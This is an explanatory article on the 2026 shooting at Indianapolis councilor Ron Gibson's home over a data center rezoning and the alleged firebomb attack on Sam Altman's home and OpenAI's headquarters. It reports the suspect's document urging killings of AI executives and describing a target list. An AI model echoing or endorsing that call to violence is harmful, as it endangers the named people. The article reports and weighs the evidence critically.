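# The Ron Gibson shooting and the attacks on Sam Altman's home in April 2026

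## The Indianapolis data center dispute and opposition to AI before April 2026

On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councilor who had backed a data center in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". On 10 April, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, and then went to the company's headquarters. On 12 April, someone reportedly fired a shot from a car outside Altman's home, though whether Altman was the target is still disputed.

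The Indianapolis shooting followed six months of argument over a zoning petition. Gibson is a Democrat who represents District 8 on the City-County Council. The district includes Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood on the near northeast side. In 2025 Metrobloks, a Los Angeles startup, asked the city for permission to build a data center there, which would house computers that store data and run online services, including AI.

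### What Metrobloks proposed

The plan covered 13.68 acres near 25th Street and Sherman Drive, with houses and shops on one side and a railroad on another. The city planners' report, part of the Metropolitan Development Commission's *Meeting Notice* (2026), describes two buildings, one of about 112,640 square feet with 25 generators and one of about 55,500 square feet with 11. Metrobloks put the cost at $500 million and wanted to build up to 70 feet high where the rules allowed 38. The Indiana Lawyer's *Martindale-Brightwood residents cite environmental concerns in suit against data center plan* gives the facility's capacity as 75 megawatts. At full load, it would draw about as much power as 60,000 American homes use on average.

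Metrobloks nevertheless described itself as a small business building small data centers in cities, which was fair by the industry's standards. Two weeks before it ruled on Metrobloks, the same commission approved a project elsewhere in Indianapolis that would cover roughly 18 football fields.

A drive-in theater stood on the land until the 1980s. Supporters of the project said the site had been vacant for 40 years, though the planners recorded its current use as truck and trailer parking. Mirror Indy (2025), a local nonprofit newsroom, called it a brownfield, meaning that earlier uses may have polluted it, but there was little evidence that they had. Indy Economic Development, a nonprofit that the mayor's administration set up to attract employers, wrote to the commission that Metrobloks had outlined cleanup measures at the site and that city staff had validated them. Before the final hearing,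 however, the planners determined that the contamination documents on file covered only a neighboring parcel outside the rezoning. When Indy Economic Development (2026) wrote again on 1 April, it no longer cited cleanup as a reason to back the project.

Mirror Indy (2026) reported that the data center would generate an estimated $10 million a year in property tax and that Metrobloks had pledged $2.5 million for affordable housing and infrastructure in the neighborhood. Ernest Popescu, the company's chief executive, said the community money could rise to $20 million depending on the size of its tax abatement, so the city might in effect fund part of the increase through lost revenue.

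Jobs were a weaker selling point. Rauworth (2026) noted in *Metrobloks data center moves forward in Martindale Brightwood after rezoning approval* that earlier coverage had mentioned dozens of jobs. The planners supported a smaller parking lot, reasoning that a working data center needs fewer employees than ordinary industry or offices.

### The residents' objections and Gibson's answer

Residents pointed first to the harm industry had already done to Martindale-Brightwood, where railroads and lead smelters operated for decades and left contaminated soil when they closed. "This neighborhood is no stranger to predatory developers," said Jasmine Buchanan of the local community development corporation (WBOI, 2026). Residents had also written a quality-of-life plan for 2025 to 2030, which did not call for a data center on that lot. Cierra Johnson, president of the neighborhood group One Voice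 Martindale Brightwood, called the $2.5 million "pennies in exchange for our health and well being". Protesters outside the final hearing carried signs calling data centers "the new redlining", a reference to the old practice of denying loans and investment to Black neighborhoods.

Their practical complaints concerned power, water, noise and pollution, and these do not all stand up equally well.

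The objection about water use looks like the weakest. Metrobloks planned a closed-loop cooling system, which is filled once and then recirculates the same water. WFYI's *Indianapolis council approves data center for Martindale-Brightwood* (2026) puts the amount at about 19,000 gallons for the first building and 47,500 for the second, enough to fill a few backyard swimming pools. These are the developer's figures, but nothing in the planners' report contradicts them.

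The objection to noise was stronger. A study that Metrobloks submitted found that the chilled-water units and generators would exceed recommended noise levels without sound barriers. Because the Indianapolis ordinance sets no limit, the consultants took their recommended level of 55 decibels at a house's property line from other Indiana towns and federal guidelines. Residents therefore relied on the conditions that the city attached to this one project to limit the noise.

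Metrobloks' lawyer, Tyler Ochs, promised that the company would cover all the project's utility and infrastructure costs. This addressed the worry about who would pay to connect the site, but did less to address the broader fear, which state Representative Gregory Porter voiced, that already high electric bills would rise further.

Gibson had heard these objections and disagreed. In a January letter to the commission, he declared "strong support" for the project and attributed his constituents' concerns to confusion with other data centers (Benson, 2026). He argued that this one was smaller, would not compete with homes for water, would have sound barriers, and would bring construction work, followed by jobs in landscaping and building maintenance. He also called the project a rare chance to make productive use of a long-dormant site, according to WFYI's *Martindale-Brightwood data center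 advances despite months of resident pushback* (2026). Some of his arguments were reasonable, particularly the one about water, but "confusion" poorly described the residents' main complaint, which was that industry had poisoned their soil before and the city was about to approve more industry.

At that stage Gibson was one of only two people to have written in favor, against several dozen opposed. The project later gained the support of the Indy Chamber, several labor unions and the Greater Indianapolis NAACP, according to Mirror Indy. Mayor Joe Hogsett's office said it stayed out of zoning decisions, although Hogsett chaired the board of Indy Economic Development, which had endorsed the project. In February, six of Gibson's fellow Democrats on the council sided with the residents and asked Metrobloks to pause or withdraw until the city had written rules for data centers.

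### Who decides a rezoning, and whether Gibson voted

Indianapolis had no zoning category for data centers, so Metrobloks had to fit its project into the existing ones. It asked for the land to be rezoned from a light industrial category to a flexible one that permits a custom mix of uses. It also asked for exceptions, called variances, to the rules on height, distance from the street and parking. The City-County Council has a say over rezonings but not over variances, according to a guide for residents by Mirror Indy (2026).

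A rezoning petition passes through these stages:

1. The developer files the petition and notifies nearby owners, neighborhood representatives and councilors.
2. A city planner studies it and makes a recommendation. Here the planners recommended approval, because the land-use plan already marked the site for light industry, and attached conditions on sound barriers, screening and the hours for testing equipment.
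3. A hearing examiner, an official who works for the commission, listens to both sides and makes a second recommendation. The councilor for the district may comment.
4. The Metropolitan Development Commission, a nine-member board, decides. If either side has appealed the examiner's recommendation, it hears the case again; otherwise it adopts the recommendation.
5. The City-County Council gives final approval, normally by passing a whole batch of rezonings at once. Only the councilor for the district can "call down" a petition so that the council considers it separately. The council must then agree to take it up, and opponents need 15 councilors to block it.

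Neighborhood organizations twice had the examiner's hearing postponed, moving it from December to 12 February 2026. The examiner, Judy Weerts Hall, recommended approval that day, and the residents appealed. The commission was due to rule on 4 March, but Gibson surprised many people by asking for another month to "inform the community more about the benefits", and the commission agreed. On 1 April, after a hearing of about two hours, it approved the rezoning by 6 votes to 2. The members did not explain their votes.

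Gibson did not vote in the Metropolitan Development Commission's 6-2 decision because he was not a member. *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) wrongly reported that he was among the city leaders who voted. The roster printed with the commission's agenda for that day (Metropolitan Development Commission, 2026) lists nine members, five appointed by the mayor and four by the council, and Gibson is not among them. *A councilmember backed a data center project* (Angelo, 2026) also states that he did not sit on the commission.

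Gibson still had more influence than an ordinary supporter. He spoke for the project before the examiner in February and before the commission in April, and he alone could call the petition down for a separate council debate, which a majority of the councilors present would have had to agree to hold. In 2025, the councilor for Franklin Township, elsewhere in the city, used that power on a Google project, and Google withdrew after a majority of the council came out against it. After the vote on 1 April, Gibson announced that he would not do the same for Martindale-Brightwood. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* described that choice as coming close to guaranteeing the project's passage. Opponents who blamed Gibson for voting on 1 April were mistaken, because he had no vote that day, but he did decline to seek a council debate.

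### Altman, OpenAI and two kinds of opposition to AI

Sam Altman had no reported part in the Indianapolis dispute. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and has been its chief executive since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023 when the board dismissed and then reinstated him. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made him probably the best-known person in the AI industry. He has also been one of the more prominent people in the industry to warn about AI's dangers. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

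That fear belongs to a different movement from the one in Martindale-Brightwood, though news coverage often files both under "backlash to AI".

Local opposition to data centers comes from residents near the proposed sites, clergy, environmental groups and local politicians of both parties. They want to stop a particular project, or at least to set rules on where data centers can go and who pays for their power. Josh Riddick, an organizer with the Black Church Coalition, warned the commission that if it approved this project next to a grocery store and a library, "a data center can go anywhere". Such campaigns often succeed, and the Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, counted more than a dozen projects in the state that had lost their rezoning bids by April 2026. By mid-June, a dozen Indiana counties had paused new data centers and two had banned them, according to Axios'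 *No more delays for Indy's data center rules* (2026).

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. People who worry about it include leading AI researchers, some heads of AI companies and campaign groups, but they disagree about what to do. Altman has held that companies like OpenAI should build the technology carefully. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants an international agreement to halt development of the most powerful systems until developers can show that those systems are safe.

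In their reported remarks at the hearings, Johnson, Riddick and Porter talked about health, zoning, utility bills and who would profit, and none of them argued that AI might escape human control. Moving the Metrobloks project to an empty field two counties away would have given most of the Martindale-Brightwood campaign what it wanted, but it would not have helped someone who feared extinction from AI. That person would have had no reason to oppose a data center that only stored bank records, while the campaign's objections would have remained.

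Opposition to data centers overlaps somewhat with the movement to pause AI. AI companies make their systems more capable partly by running them on more computers, so a moratorium on data centers could serve both causes, and by April 2026 politicians in several states had introduced one. Both movements also use the word "pause", although the six Indianapolis councilors wanted a pause until the city wrote its rules, while PauseAI wants the whole industry to pause. Both distrust large technology companies; Porter attacked "big tech oligarchs" for reshaping local communities. Altman is an obvious figure for either to resent, since he has warned that AI could be catastrophic while leading OpenAI, which announced plans with its partners in January 2025 to spend up to $500 billion on data centers.

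The public was souring on AI in general. Angelo cites a poll of registered voters, recent as of early April 2026, in which 26% viewed AI favorably and 46% negatively. The poll measured attitudes to AI as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of the 46% were thinking of their electric bills, their jobs or human extinction.

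## 6 April: the shooting at Ron Gibson's home

Someone fired a gun at the front door of Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis early on Easter Monday, 6 April 2026, while he and his 8-year-old son were inside. The bullets shattered the glass storm door and left holes across the entrance, according to the Indianapolis Recorder. A handwritten note on the doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS". Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt.

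Five days earlier, Gibson had spoken in favor of the Metrobloks rezoning before the Metropolitan Development Commission, and the crowd had booed him. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reports that shortly afterwards, most people in the room stood up to show they disapproved of the project.

### What Gibson reported and what police found

Most of the detail comes from Gibson. In a written statement that day, which the television station WRTV published in full, he said 13 shots were fired between about 12:45 and 12:50 a.m. He wrote that the gunfire woke him and his son, and that he immediately ran to reassure the boy. He said the bullets struck a few steps from the dining table where his son had been playing with Legos the day before. Gibson also supplied the photographs of the door and the note that news outlets published.

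The note was in a zip-closed bag, according to CBS News. Gibson's statement and most reports place it on the doorstep. Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?* places it under the doormat, but it wrongly states that Gibson had voted for the data center, so his own account is safer to rely on.

According to WFYI's *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (2026), police officers responded to a report of shots fired just after 9 a.m. and found evidence of gunshots. They reported no injuries and called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident". The police statement, as news outlets relayed it, included no time for the shooting, number of shots or motive. The figures of 13 shots and 12:45 a.m. come from Gibson, though many headlines and summaries present them as fact.

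Eight hours passed between the shots and the call to police. Gibson told reporters that evening that he had mistaken the noise for breaking glass and did not realize until morning that bullets had hit the house, according to Axios and Indy Politics, a local political news site. Moneywise's *Indianapolis city councillor says his home was shot at 13 times* summarizes a fuller account he gave to the IndyStar newspaper. In it, he said he heard several loud bangs close to 1 a.m., went back to bed without turning on a light, and saw the holes hours later on his way home from the gym.

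These explanations are hard to reconcile with the written statement, in which the "sound of gunfire" woke father and son. Accounts also differ on whether the boy woke. According to Indy Politics, Gibson told reporters that his son had been asleep and knew nothing of what had happened, while Axios reported from the same evening that both woke to the sound of breaking glass.

The differences are probably minor. Gibson may not have recognised the noise during the night, but he knew what it was by the time he wrote his statement. A child could have woken, heard that everything was fine and never learned about the bullets. The officers' findings confirm that someone shot at the house.

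The number of shots is less certain than the headlines suggest. Someone who mistook the gunfire for breaking glass is unlikely to have counted 13 shots, so the figure presumably rests on what Gibson or the police found in the morning. Indy Politics reported that Gibson gave a range of 13 to 15 that evening. His statement refers to "an individual", but the early reports mention no witness or video, so the idea that one person acted alone is also an assumption.

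### The investigation

The Indianapolis Metropolitan Police Department is leading the investigation and the FBI is assisting, an FBI spokesperson told ABC News (Sarnoff, 2026). The police department's North District Violent Crimes Task Force is handling the case (Mirror Indy, 2026). Gibson also thanked Homeland Security, and Indy Politics reported that the federal department had people at the house.

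Police called the shooting "isolated" and "targeted", presumably meaning that the shooter had chosen this house and that they saw no wider danger. They did not say why the shooter had chosen it. CBS News and Fortune (2026) wrote that the shooting appeared to be politically motivated, which was a reasonable inference from the note but not a police finding.

Police had no suspect that Monday and asked anyone with information to contact the department or Crime Stoppers of Central Indiana. The Indianapolis Recorder's report of the appeal mentioned no reward. Moneywise reported that there were still no arrests that Thursday morning, and WFYI reported the same on 4 May, four weeks after the shooting.

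That is the latest report to address the question directly. No arrest, named suspect, charge or reward appears to have been made public between then and early December 2026. This is weaker evidence than a new police statement would be, because investigators may have a suspect they have not named, and a minor development could have received little coverage.

### Reactions in Indianapolis and beyond

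On the day of the shooting, Gibson wrote, "This will not deter me." That evening, with fellow councilors around him, he repeated to reporters that he had made "the right decision" in supporting the data center. He said he accepted disagreement but not threats. He also said that his faith called him to forgive, and that he "would just ask why."

The City-County Council held its monthly meeting that night with extra security. The Metrobloks rezoning was not on the agenda. Council President Maggie Lewis had already called the shooting an "act of intimidation" and "an alarming and unacceptable escalation" in a statement. At the meeting, she apologized to Gibson for what had happened to him and promised him the council's support.

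The council's Republicans said they were "outraged and disturbed". Their leader, Brian Mowery, told Indy Politics that "this isn't the Wild West" and that residents who disliked a councilor's decision should respond at the ballot box. Mayor Joe Hogsett wrote that "violence is never the answer" and promised to use all available resources to find those responsible. Metrobloks said it was "shocked and deeply saddened".

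Protect Martindale-Brightwood, a group residents had formed to fight the data center, condemned the shooting the same day and said it had no connection to "any signage or messaging at the scene". It told WFYI that it opposed the project because of its effects on the environment and the neighborhood and because residents deserved a say, and that it would continue its opposition through "constructive dialogue, civic engagement, and lawful action". The group had good reason to speak quickly, because it was still trying to persuade the council to reject the rezoning and the shooting had given the project's supporters a way to discredit it.

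Some of the industry's advocates in Washington did use it that way. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a new trade group that promotes data centers, sent the press a statement from its co-chairs, former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves. They accused opponents of using "increasingly heated and false language" about harm to communities, and added, "This rhetoric has consequences." Heatmap, which covers energy and climate, printed the statement but disputed the word "false", because data centers can harm the environment and raise the cost of living.

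A more basic problem with the coalition's argument is that the police had not identified the shooter. Sinema and Graves would need to know who the shooter was and what that person had read or heard to blame the opponents' language for the shooting.

Some people online approved of the shooting. According to Heatmap, most of the comments on the news in a Facebook group called "Say NO to Data Centers" endorsed it, and the most popular one, which began with "Good", drew almost 640 likes. One user replied to the reporter's post on X that they would vote to acquit the shooter if they sat on the jury. These comments don't show that the people who wrote them lived in Indianapolis, would have done the same, or had influenced whoever did it.

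### What the note proves

The note is strong evidence that the shooting was about data centers. Gibson was the most prominent elected supporter of a disputed one, and the shooting came five days after the commission approved it. A threat at that point could still have had an effect. Gibson had announced that he would not call the rezoning down for a separate debate, but he had about a month to change his mind before the council's vote. The bag suggests that whoever left the note prepared it before reaching the house.

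Earlier threats over data centers elsewhere make this motive easier to believe. Heatmap counted the Gibson shooting as the third incident of 2026 that pointed toward violence. In February, police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a man for threatening to shoot employees of a data center developer. In March, a California company sued activists who had allegedly suggested assassinating people involved in its project. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the Soufan Center, which studies extremism, told Heatmap that online talk of physical action against data centers and the people behind them had spiked since early 2024. She expected more sabotage of buildings and equipment, but no "huge uptick" in violence against people.

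All this assumes that the person who fired the gun also left the note. That is very likely, since the shooting and the note were at the same door on the same night. But Gibson found the note in the morning, and nothing else on the public record connects it to the shooting. Someone with a different grudge against Gibson could also have written it to mislead the police, although no reported evidence suggests this. Fingerprints, handwriting or spent cartridges might settle the question, but police have not announced any such findings.

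The three-word note also does not show who the shooter was or where they came from. It refers to data centers in the plural and does not mention Metrobloks, Martindale-Brightwood or Gibson. Residents elsewhere in Indianapolis were fighting other projects, including one by Sabey Data Centers in Decatur Township. The shooter may have been a neighbor who had attended every hearing, or someone from across the county who had seen Gibson's name in the news that week.

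The wording also does not tie the shooter to an organization. "No data centers" is a simple slogan that opponents with no contact with one another could easily arrive at. Protect Martindale-Brightwood's denial is not conclusive, since a guilty group would also deny involvement, but police have not publicly linked the group to the shooting, and it had spent months working through hearings, petitions and public meetings.

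It is also a stretch to treat the note as a statement about AI. Fortune introduced the shooting as a case of the "backlash to AI infrastructure" turning violent, which fairly reflects the growing use of data centers for AI but isn't evidence of what the shooter believed. Jordyn Abrams, who researches extremism at George Washington University, told the Associated Press that data centers had become a target for extremists with anti-technology, anti-government and pro-environment views, and a symbol for grievances across the political spectrum (*Indianapolis councilman says shots fired at home*, 2026). Someone angry about polluted soil, noise or electric bills could have written the note without having an opinion on AI.

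It is harder to judge whether the shooter meant to kill anyone. The note points toward intimidation, because a warning is of little use unless its target survives to read it. But people were asleep in the house, and the shooter, who fired about a dozen shots at the front door, was at best indifferent to hitting someone.

### The data center after the shooting

The shooting did not stop the Metrobloks project, if that was the shooter's aim. Gibson did not change his position, and the City-County Council approved the rezoning on 4 May.

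Another councilor, Jesse Brown, tried that evening to pull the petition from the agenda, which would have delayed the vote and required a public hearing. He failed because he did not represent the district, according to a later version of WFYI's report. "Why would we not err on the side of just calling for a vote," he asked afterwards. Brown did persuade the council to pass a nonbinding resolution urging the Metropolitan Development Commission to temporarily suspend approvals of "high-impact" data centers.

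On 1 May, the Hoosier Environmental Council, a statewide group, and five people who live in or own homes near the site petitioned for judicial review, asking a judge to decide whether the commission had acted lawfully and to overturn its 1 April decision. The Indiana Lawyer described the petition as a challenge to the rezoning, while Mirror Indy (2026) described it as a challenge to the variances. The petitioners argued that the data center would threaten progress in cleaning up the neighborhood and continue a "legacy of environmental racism", according to WFYI (2026).

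On 10 August the council voted 23-1 to pause new data center approvals in Marion County, which includes Indianapolis, through 2027, and sent the measure to the commission for final approval. The pause would not help Martindale-Brightwood, because it exempted three projects that the city had already approved: Metrobloks, the Sabey campus and a campus that the Atlanta company DC Blox planned near the Irvington neighborhood (WFYI, 2026).

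Since the summer, the main argument over Metrobloks has been about money. In July, city development staff recommended $56 million in tax breaks, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indy development staff recommend $56M in tax breaks for Martindale-Brightwood data center* (2026). The article put the project's cost at $250 million, half the usual figure. Metrobloks in turn offered $22.5 million for the neighborhood, about 40% of the value of the tax breaks and up from the $2.5 million it had pledged before the rezoning.

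Indy Economic Development held a public meeting on 7 October to discuss the offer, but many of those who came still did not want the data center on any terms, according to *Residents leave data center meeting with more questions than answers* (Benson, 2026). Cierra Johnson, the president of One Voice Martindale Brightwood, lives near the site and said she had considered moving away. "I cannot sacrifice the health and safety of my family for any reason," she said.

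The opponents took some encouragement on 2 December, when DC Blox withdrew its request for $113 million in tax breaks, leaving the future of its $2 billion campus elsewhere in the city unclear (Fenwick 2026, *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks*). The next day, eight residents of Irvington and Martindale-Brightwood gathered outside the City-County Building to demand that the city refuse Metrobloks too.

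Their difficulty is that a different body will decide the Metrobloks request. According to Focal News' *Martindale Brightwood Residents Face Unelected Board in Data Center Tax Fight* (2026), the DC Blox site lay in a special tax district, so the elected council had to vote on that company's request, and councilors seemed ready to reject it. The Metrobloks site is not in such a district, so the appointed Metropolitan Development Commission will decide. The commission had two vacancies in early December, and Metrobloks needed four votes from the seven remaining members. In September the same commission had approved a $240 million package for Sabey.

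Focal News valued the Metrobloks tax breaks at more than $183 million, over three times the $56 million that Benson and the Indianapolis Business Journal reported. The outlets may have been counting different taxes or different periods, but the lower figure is better supported, because two established local newsrooms reported it independently and the Focal News article has no byline. The data center was earlier estimated to bring in $10 million a year in property tax, so the tax breaks would equal between five and six years of that revenue at $56 million, or about 18 years at $183 million.

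Indy Economic Development had postponed the vote several times, and as of 3 December it expected the commission to hear Metrobloks's case on 16 December. Even a refusal would not necessarily stop the data center, because the company already has its zoning and could build at greater cost without the tax breaks. The residents' court case was still pending.

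## 10 April: the firebomb at Sam Altman's home and the attack on OpenAI's headquarters

Early on Friday 10 April 2026, four days after the shooting in Indianapolis, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's property in the Russian Hill neighborhood of San Francisco. The firebomb set fire to the top of a gate. Less than an hour and a half later, a man with a jug of kerosene struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Police arrested the man there, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from the Houston suburb of Spring, Texas. Prosecutors accuse him of both attacks. He has pleaded not guilty in state court, and his lawyers say he was in a mental health crisis.

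The most detailed official account is the criminal complaint of 13 April, which opened the federal case. Most of it is a sworn statement by Alexis Villalobos, an FBI special agent who investigates domestic terrorism. Villalobos wrote in *Criminal Complaint* (2026) that the statement covers only the facts that seemed necessary to establish probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Moreno-Gama had committed the crimes. Some of those facts came from witnesses and other officers, whose words Villalobos summarized. Altman appears as "Victim-1" and OpenAI as "Company-1".

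### The journey from Texas

Villalobos wrote that Moreno-Gama traveled from Texas to California, but gave no date, route or means of transport. The same day, San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins's office alleged in *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) that Moreno-Gama had brought a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets. Villalobos's inventory of what police found on Moreno-Gama when they arrested him includes neither a knife nor a gun.

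Later reporting may explain the gun. In June, the local news site SFist (2026) summarized records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle. The records showed that Moreno-Gama checked into a hotel near Union Square on 6 April, spent the night of 8 April in Redding, roughly 200 miles north, and returned to the San Francisco hotel on 9 April, the day before the attack. On 12 April, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him. Jenkins's office announced its charges the next day, so it probably meant this gun. If so, Moreno-Gama left it behind when he set out for Altman's home.

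The federal charge of possessing an "unregistered firearm" refers to the incendiary devices, which federal law counts as firearms, not to that gun.

The authorities had not said why he went to Redding. They were also trying to identify a young woman who had called the hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him. SFist reported that police thought she might be a co-conspirator, but the call is weak evidence of a plot. She could have been a friend who knew nothing about his plans, and Villalobos described the attack without mentioning anyone else taking part.

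### The fire at the gate

Villalobos put the attack at about 3:37 a.m. and described the scene as two neighboring residences, both owned by Altman. Most news reports refer simply to his home. According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama threw one lit device at the property, starting a fire on top of the second residence's driveway gate, and then fled.

The evidence for the firebombing is surveillance video from the property, and the complaint reproduces several stills. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) describes them as showing a person in a dark hoodie and pants approaching the driveway and tossing the device, which lands on top of a metal gate and starts a small fire. Police said the attacker left on foot.

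Other accounts give times from 3:30 to 4:12 a.m. The District Attorney's office said 3:30. OpenAI's security team told employees 3:45, in a message that Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco newsroom, quoted from Wired. The Associated Press reported "about 4 a.m." KPRC's *Houston-area man facing federal charges for attack targeting OpenAI founder Sam Altman* (2026) attributes 4:12 to Luke Martin, a deputy chief of the San Francisco police.

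The later times probably refer to the police response. Mission Local, citing the Chronicle, reported that officers responded to the fire at 4:12. But Futurism's *Under Siege* cites the same newspaper for a response at around 3:43, so it is unclear how quickly police came. Villalobos's time of 3:37 is the best available for the attack itself because it is precise and sworn, and investigators already had the surveillance footage. However, Villalobos did not explain the basis for that time.

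The fire did little damage. Bystanders had put it out before officers arrived, according to KTVU's *FBI raids home connected to suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail attack*, and police recovered evidence of an incendiary device. OpenAI gave employees a slightly different account, saying the device landed nearby and went out, causing "only minimal damage". No report describes fire reaching either house.

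Nobody was hurt. Jenkins said that a security guard was at the property, and her office named the guard as the second victim in its attempted murder charges. It is less clear whether Altman was there; officials had not said by the first court hearing on 14 April, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home set to appear*. The District Attorney's office alleged that Moreno-Gama chose an hour when his target "would be sleeping and most vulnerable", but this allegation is about what he expected and does not show that Altman was home.

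After the attack, the police department emailed its officers a photo of the suspect. Mission Local obtained a copy. It shows a young man standing in front of a white SUV with what looks like a bottle in one hand. His hoodie and sweatpants are light-colored, but the Associated Press described the clothes in the complaint's stills as dark. Infrared security cameras can make dark fabric look pale at night, which may explain the difference.

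### The attempt on OpenAI's headquarters

Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay at about 5 a.m., according to Villalobos. The building is about three miles from Altman's home. Villalobos did not say how Moreno-Gama got there, but he would have had time to walk.

Surveillance cameras recorded this scene too. In the stills, Moreno-Gama takes kerosene out of his backpack, carries a chair toward the glass doors and hits them with it. Security staff then approach him while he holds the kerosene. Fox News (2026) reported that he threw the chair at the doors, but Villalobos wrote that he used it to hit them.

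The evidence for what he said is weaker than the evidence for what he did. According to security personnel cited by Villalobos, he said he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. The complaint gives only the gist of his words ("in sum and substance"), and Villalobos cited no recording of them.

Officials and reporters dropped some of that caution as they repeated the story. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) states that Moreno-Gama made the threat, without mentioning the guards. KTVU put a version of the threat in quotation marks, with "everyone" in place of "anyone".

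An emergency dispatch recording nonetheless supports part of the guards' account. *20-year-old arrested after throwing Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home* (Pena, 2026) quotes a dispatcher who, at about 5 a.m., relayed a report from security that a man was threatening to burn down the building. The dispatcher added that the man was holding a jug and "claims there's kerosene in it". The guards had reported a threat of arson while the man was still outside, before they had any reason to shape their story for a court case. The quoted part of the recording does not include a threat to kill people.

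Villalobos accused Moreno-Gama of trying to set fire to the headquarters but did not describe him lighting anything there. The District Attorney's office said security stopped him from getting in. None of the accounts mentions a fire, broken glass or an injury at the building.

SFist (2026) reported that day that officers reached the headquarters at 5:07 a.m. Martin said they "immediately recognized him as the same individual from the earlier incident" (ABC News, *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*, 2026). They arrested the suspect and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a blue lighter and a document. Villalobos did not say how many devices the suspect had. The county jail booked him at around 1 p.m.

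Police caught Moreno-Gama at the headquarters, so there is little doubt that he was the man there. Taken together, the evidence that he also attacked Altman's home is strong. The complaint places images from the two scenes side by side, and Villalobos concluded that Moreno-Gama "appeared to be the offender" at both. He was also carrying more incendiary devices and a document about killing Altman. His public defender, Diamond Ward, did not contest his identity when she spoke to reporters in April. She argued that an acute mental health crisis had driven his actions and that prosecutors had overcharged "a property crime, at best".

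### "Your Last Warning"

The document is the most direct evidence of motive, although the complaint quotes only short excerpts. Villalobos called it a "three-part series" that Moreno-Gama had apparently written, and said it opposed AI and the executives of AI companies. News outlets often called it a manifesto and referred to the whole document as "Your Last Warning", but that is the title of the first part, where Moreno-Gama's name follows it.

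In that first part, he said he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman. He added that if he was going to advocate for others to kill and commit crimes, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was sincere. He then listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be board members and chief executives of AI companies, along with investors.

The U.S. Attorney's Office described this part more fully than Villalobos did, saying that the defendant had advocated killing and committing other crimes against the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, and had asked others to join his movement. Given that appeal, the list looks like suggested targets for other people. The complaint does not describe him going to any of the other addresses.

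The second part is titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". Villalobos summarized it in one sentence as a discussion of the purported risk AI poses to humanity. Moreno-Gama had written about existential risk from AI before. A person can accept that the risk is real without accepting his conclusion about violence, and the complaint's summary does not show how he reached that conclusion from the risk.

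The third part is a letter addressed to Altman "if you make it". Moreno-Gama wrote that if Altman lived "by some miracle", he would take it as a divine sign that Altman should redeem himself.

The wording suggests that he wrote the document before the attack. "Killed /attempted to kill" covers either outcome, and the letter would make sense only if Altman survived. The U.S. Attorney's Office said that he "admitted to attempting to kill" Altman in the document, but if he wrote it beforehand, it was closer to a statement of intent than a confession. It is still strong evidence for the prosecution, because a person who only wanted to damage a gate would have had no reason to write it.

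He also appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas on the day of the attack. Villalobos did not say when the email was sent, but police arrested the suspect soon after 5 a.m., so he must have sent it before the firebombing or between the two attacks, unless he had scheduled it. The email suggests that he wanted people to read his explanation even if police seized the copy he was carrying.

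### The search in Texas and the officials' statements

On the day of the attack, investigators did not yet know what had led to it. Pena reported that, according to people briefed on the investigation, investigators were considering a mental health incident, an angry current or former employee, and domestic terrorism.

They were much more certain by Monday 13 April. That morning, FBI agents searched Moreno-Gama's home in Spring. The bureau's Houston office called the search a "court-authorized law enforcement operation", according to KPRC. The Associated Press reported that the agents stayed for several hours. The next day, SFist (2026) noted that it was unclear what they had found. The complaint, which Villalobos swore that Monday, cites no evidence from the house.

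Later that day, the FBI, the San Francisco police and federal and local prosecutors held a joint news conference in San Francisco. Matt Cobo, the acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". The journey, the list of names and the document support that description, but they do not establish Moreno-Gama's mental state.

Jenkins called the attack "willful, deliberate and premeditated", according to Fox News, and said her office regarded it as an attempt on Altman's life. The federal charges concern property damage and possession of the devices, but the U.S. Attorney's Office said that, according to the complaint, Moreno-Gama had traveled to San Francisco "in order to kill" Altman. Villalobos never states the purpose of the trip in those terms, though it is a fair inference from the document, particularly since Moreno-Gama reached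 San Francisco days before the attack.

U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said that his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had acted to change public policy or to coerce government and other officials. Some reports did not make this condition clear. KPRC, for example, opened its article by saying that the authorities were already treating the attack as domestic terrorism, and gave the condition further down.

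The passages in the complaint don't settle Missakian's question. Moreno-Gama addressed Altman and people who might follow his own example, and his list consisted of executives, board members and investors. Villalobos quoted no demand for a law or a government decision. Someone who hoped to frighten AI companies into stopping their work might also have hoped to change policy, but investigators would need more of Moreno-Gama's writing, or other evidence, to show that he did.

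The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said in the federal announcement that violence "cannot be the norm for expressing disagreement". Jenkins also urged people to "turn down the temperature" when they talk about AI and to avoid language that could incite violence.

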